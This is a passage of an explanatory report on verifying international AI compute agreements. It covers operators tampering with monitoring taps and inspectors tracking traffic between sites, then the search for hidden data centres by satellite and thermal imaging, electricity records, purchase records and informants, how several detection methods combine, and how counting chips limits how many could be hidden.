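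The operator might also tamper with the taps. Switching one off wouldn't work, because the inspectors would notice the missing hashes, so the operator would have to make it produce believable false ones. *A system overview* proposes that several devices from different suppliers compute each hash, so the attack would have to fool all of them. An operator who wants to stay in the agreement would also have to succeed every time. According to the draft, though, attackers could practise on copies of the equipment until they had a reliable method. Seals would help, but the draft relies mainly on guards and cameras.

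A failed match could mean that the operator cheated or that a computer made a mistake. *A system overview* proposes testing the system for common faults and agreeing in advance on how to investigate failures. Another commenter worried that inspectors would get so used to false alarms that they would ignore real cheating. This is a serious problem for the automated AI inspectors that the draft would use to judge whether a request had a forbidden purpose. It matters less for exact re-running, where an honest operator should rarely fail.

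Traffic between data centres is harder to explain than customers' requests, because sites that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. Cankaya expects future clusters to be large enough to do the main stage of training without linking sites. If operators insist on training across sites, inspectors could treat each site separately and watch randomly chosen links between them. If an operator misused one of 100 links continuously and inspectors watched a random link each hour, they would have a 95% chance of watching that link within 300 hours (less than two weeks), though they would still have to recognise the misuse. A commenter suggested another way to allow such training, by requiring that the hashes leaving one site match those arriving at the other.

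That works only if both sites are monitored. Another commenter pointed out that the scheme fails if an operator can build data centres that the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed, but left the problem out of the design and expects its solutions to be more political than technical.

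## Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can only install monitoring devices in data centres they know about. Sampling, seals, signed reports and location checks have the same limitation, because they all start from a list of declared chips or sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats the search for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips as a separate task. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to become unmanageable before the others, as better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a violation.

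### How chips go missing from the list

Most of the chips that could be missing were sold before anyone began tracking them. Public sources link most of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner but, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 15% to a particular building. The 15% figure comes from a project that looked only for large, visible sites, and owners would have to declare most of the rest when an agreement began. Smuggled chips are a harder problem, because their owners already have a reason to hide them. Epoch AI compares its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the entire chip stock of xAI, a leading US AI company, at the end of 2025.

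A secret factory is the least likely source of chips for hidden data centres for now. One company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, and expect this to remain true in the coming years. A known factory under-reporting its output seems a more realistic worry, particularly if its own government is the suspect. If inspectors can prevent both, no new chips will reach hidden sites, and inspectors will only have to find chips that were already missing at the start.

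### How big a hidden site would be

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an H100 draws 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to roughly a kilowatt per chip. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the site must remove. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for sites of different sizes. The floor space for 1,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents is scaled from their figure for 10,000, and the last column assumes all the chips run at full speed.

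| H100-equivalents | Power | Floor space | Typical cooling equipment | Time for a run of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 20,000 m² or more | Many cooling towers or chillers | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2,000 m² | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 200 m² | Air-cooled chillers | 4 months |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 3 years |

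The site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out mainly because of its cooling. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks unusual. The site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A container with 100 H100-equivalents needs only air conditioners like those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

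Newer chips fit more computing into the same building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by late 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. This matters less if inspectors track all new chips, because a violator would then have to use older, less efficient ones.

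### What satellites can and cannot find

The best evidence for the 10 MW level comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Because the test included only four small sites, the true detection rate for such sites could still be as high as about 50%. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the published ones.

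Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. If software examined a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 sites to rule out. Commercial images cost at least $15 per square kilometre, so photographing China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $144 million. Governments with their own satellites could do it more cheaply, but they would still have to rule out the false alarms.

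The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites whose locations were already public. One is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, planned to cover 100,000 square metres. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced yards with vehicles and building materials, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by its statement.

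The images were therefore a useful check on the developer's claims. But from the May 2024 image alone, an inspector could have concluded only that something was under construction.

The other site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 200,000 AI chips. An analyst could identify a new electrical substation and estimate its capacity at 150 MW, because it was about as large as a neighbouring one whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility's later plans matched this estimate. Estimates of the whole site's power based on its cooling equipment were much rougher, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. At a kilowatt per chip, the two ends of that range differ by 300,000 chips, so satellites can't show whether a declared data centre contains thousands of undeclared chips. To find those, inspectors would have to go inside or, as Baker suggests,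 put cameras in areas that supposedly hold no chips.

Aerial photographs also exposed a violation in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but the photographs showed 35 in April 2025. The company began removing the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Somebody had commissioned the flight to photograph the turbines, so this is again evidence about checking a known site. According to the report, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic.

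Thermal images might help find data centres in buildings that look ordinary but give off too much heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed data centres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite in orbit since March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists leaves its use on data centres to future research and gives no detection rate. Even a perfect thermal image would show a 1 MW site giving off about as much heat as any other building that uses 1 MW, and an owner could put a larger site inside a factory that is already hot.

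### Looking for the electricity

Most commercial buildings use more power during the day than at night, whereas a data centre may draw nearly the same amount around the clock. An inspector with access to a utility's records could search for customers with this steady demand. Few enough customers draw 10 MW that inspectors could check them one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. The search would also turn up cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137, as well as smelters, paper mills and chip factories. A 100 kW data centre would be much harder to find this way, because the US alone has millions of commercial customers of similar size.

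Without the utility's help, inspectors could look for the power lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that public satellite images already show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as a large data centre. It adds that an in-person inspection should be straightforward once somebody notices unusually high power consumption. That is true only if the agreement gives inspectors the right to enter.

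An owner can avoid buying power from a utility by generating it on site. This hides small sites better than large ones. The Memphis turbines were visible from the air, but a 1 MW site could use a generator like those at many hospitals.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* also suggests comparing a country's total electricity use with its reported activities, as economists have done to check China's growth figures. But a 10 MW site would add only 0.001% to the total of a country that uses 1,000 gigawatts on average, roughly China's level. National statistics aren't nearly accurate enough to reveal such a small increase.

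Other signals are weaker still. A training run's heavy traffic stays mostly inside the data centre, so someone monitoring outside networks would see little of it. Sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even underground, but only if someone places them near a building already under suspicion.

### Purchases and people

Hidden data centres also leave traces in other companies' records. Baker suggests monitoring who buys the equipment needed to build and run a data centre. An order for dozens of large chillers and transformers should be easy to notice, unless the buyer spreads it over several front companies. For a site with 1,000 chips, a buyer can get everything except the chips from companies that supply ordinary businesses.

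People may be a better source than any of these traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a supplement, but counts whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence among its six main layers of verification. These three methods exist today and don't depend on the design of the chips. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a hidden data centre and how loyal they are.

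Suppose 500 people know what a site with 100,000 chips is for, and 20 people know what a site with 1,000 chips is for. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting their site in a given year, the large site has a 99% chance of being exposed that year and the small one has an 18% chance. A state can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families, but it has many more people to control at the large site.

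### When three methods are no better than one

Suppose satellite images, electricity records and informants each have a 40% chance of revealing a hidden data centre. If they fail independently, all three miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, so the combined chance of detection is 78%. If they all fail for the same reason, the combined chance stays at 40%. An inspector who thought there was a 20% chance that the site existed would, after all three methods found nothing, lower that estimate to 5% if the failures are independent, but only to 13% if they share a cause.

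At many sites, satellite images and power monitoring are independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe them, because a building that looks normal may still use too much electricity. But a small site is harder to detect by every method, since it has less cooling equipment, uses less power, buys less and employs fewer people. Good concealment can also weaken several methods at once. If a state puts its chips under a military base, powers them with a generator and chooses its staff carefully, then satellite images, power monitoring and tips from insiders all become less effective.

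The real chance that three methods together find a violator is probably between 40% and 78%. Suppose half of violators are careless and half are careful, and each method finds 75% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Each method still finds 40% of violators on average, but the three together find 98% of the careless ones and 14% of the careful ones, or 56% overall. The figure for careful violators matters most for an agreement between rival governments.

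Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent methods wrongly flags 1% of 30,000 innocent buildings, about 890 of them will have at least one flag. An agency could investigate only buildings with two or more flags, which would leave about nine innocent ones. But if each method has a 40% chance of flagging the real site, that rule lowers the chance of investigating it from 78% to 35%. It would be better to do an inexpensive check of every flagged building, such as reviewing recent images and permits, before sending anyone.

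### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to detect, while the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. Advances in distributed training could also let many data centres work together, each of which might be too small to attract inspectors' attention.

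Other writers are more confident that large sites can be found. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says they are visible from above and usually have distinctive heat signatures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed US–China agreement, argues that most AI chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Clymer's results support this for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger would be difficult to conceal.

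404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some existing American data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or databases. Epoch AI adds that those below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Most of their owners aren't trying to hide them, and deliberately hidden sites could be harder to find. But a government has far more resources than researchers who work from public sources.

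The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Scher is also the first author of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which expects governments to locate their own chips mainly through sales records and proposes using satellites and power data to look for sites those records miss. The agreement would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. No satellite could find a group that small, so finding one would require records or informants.

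How much a search for buildings can help depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would forbid training runs above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. To exceed the highest limit in a year, a violator would need a 32 MW site with about 32,000 H100s, whereas 32 H100s would be enough to exceed the lowest.

Spreading a run across sites doesn't always help the violator avoid discovery. Suppose one site with 20,000 chips has a 90% chance of being found within a year. If the violator instead uses 20 sites with 1,000 chips each, and each has a 10% chance of being found, inspectors have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If each has only a 2% chance, that falls to 33%. Spreading helps only if each small site's chance of being found is below about 11%, or about an eighth of the large site's.

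That condition probably holds for satellites, because the cooling towers disappear below 5 to 10 MW. It may not hold for informants, because 20 sites with 20 people each would involve 400 people, nearly as many as the single large site in the earlier example. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems plausible for an operation with dozens of sites and hundreds of staff, but less so for three or four sites run by a state's security services. Finding one of 20 sites would recover only 5% of the chips, though its staff and records might lead inspectors to the others.

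### What counting chips can rule out

Inspectors can calculate an upper limit on the number of hidden chips without finding any undeclared data centres. They start with the total number of chips ever made, according to factory records, then subtract those they have verified at declared sites and those they know were destroyed. If the records are complete, the remainder is the most that could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten make a rough calculation of this kind from public data and arrive at about a million chips, or 5% of the total they consider. They treat this as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

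A million chips would be enough for any run discussed here, so the records would have to be much better than today's public data. The table uses the estimated mid-2026 stock of 31 million H100-equivalents. It assumes the worst case, in which one violator has all the unaccounted chips and runs them together at full speed.

| Share of stock unaccounted for | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 5 × 10^26 | Time for a run of 10^25 |
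|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 310,000 | 19 days | 9 hours |
| 0.1% | 31,000 | 6 months | 4 days |
| 0.01% | 3,100 | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| 0.001% | 310 | 51 years | 1 year |

To rule out a hidden run of 5 × 10^26 operations within a year, inspectors have to account for all but about one chip in 2,000, and for a run of 10^25, all but one in 100,000. Serial numbers make this accuracy possible in principle, but not for chips with no record. If 2% of the stock breaks each year and owners throw away one in 20 of the broken chips without documentation, inspectors would lose track of 31,000 H100-equivalents a year. An agreement could require owners to hand over every broken chip, but this wouldn't cover chips thrown away before the agreement began.

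The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, thinks that the US and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes a more detailed estimate from the group. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without the US getting unambiguous evidence. That would be 31,000 to 434,000 H100-equivalents, based on the mid-2026 stock. Even the low end would be enough for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about six months.

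This range describes how much a state could divert, not its chance of keeping the chips hidden afterwards. The team said in a reply that its median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, for the much larger stock in the scenario, is "before accounting for detection". It also said in the post that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The group is less worried than one might expect from these numbers, because it calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors with a 20% chance of finding the project each year would have an 89% chance of finding it within ten years. But 1,000 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10^25 operations in four months, and the same inspectors would have only about a 7% chance of finding them in that time.
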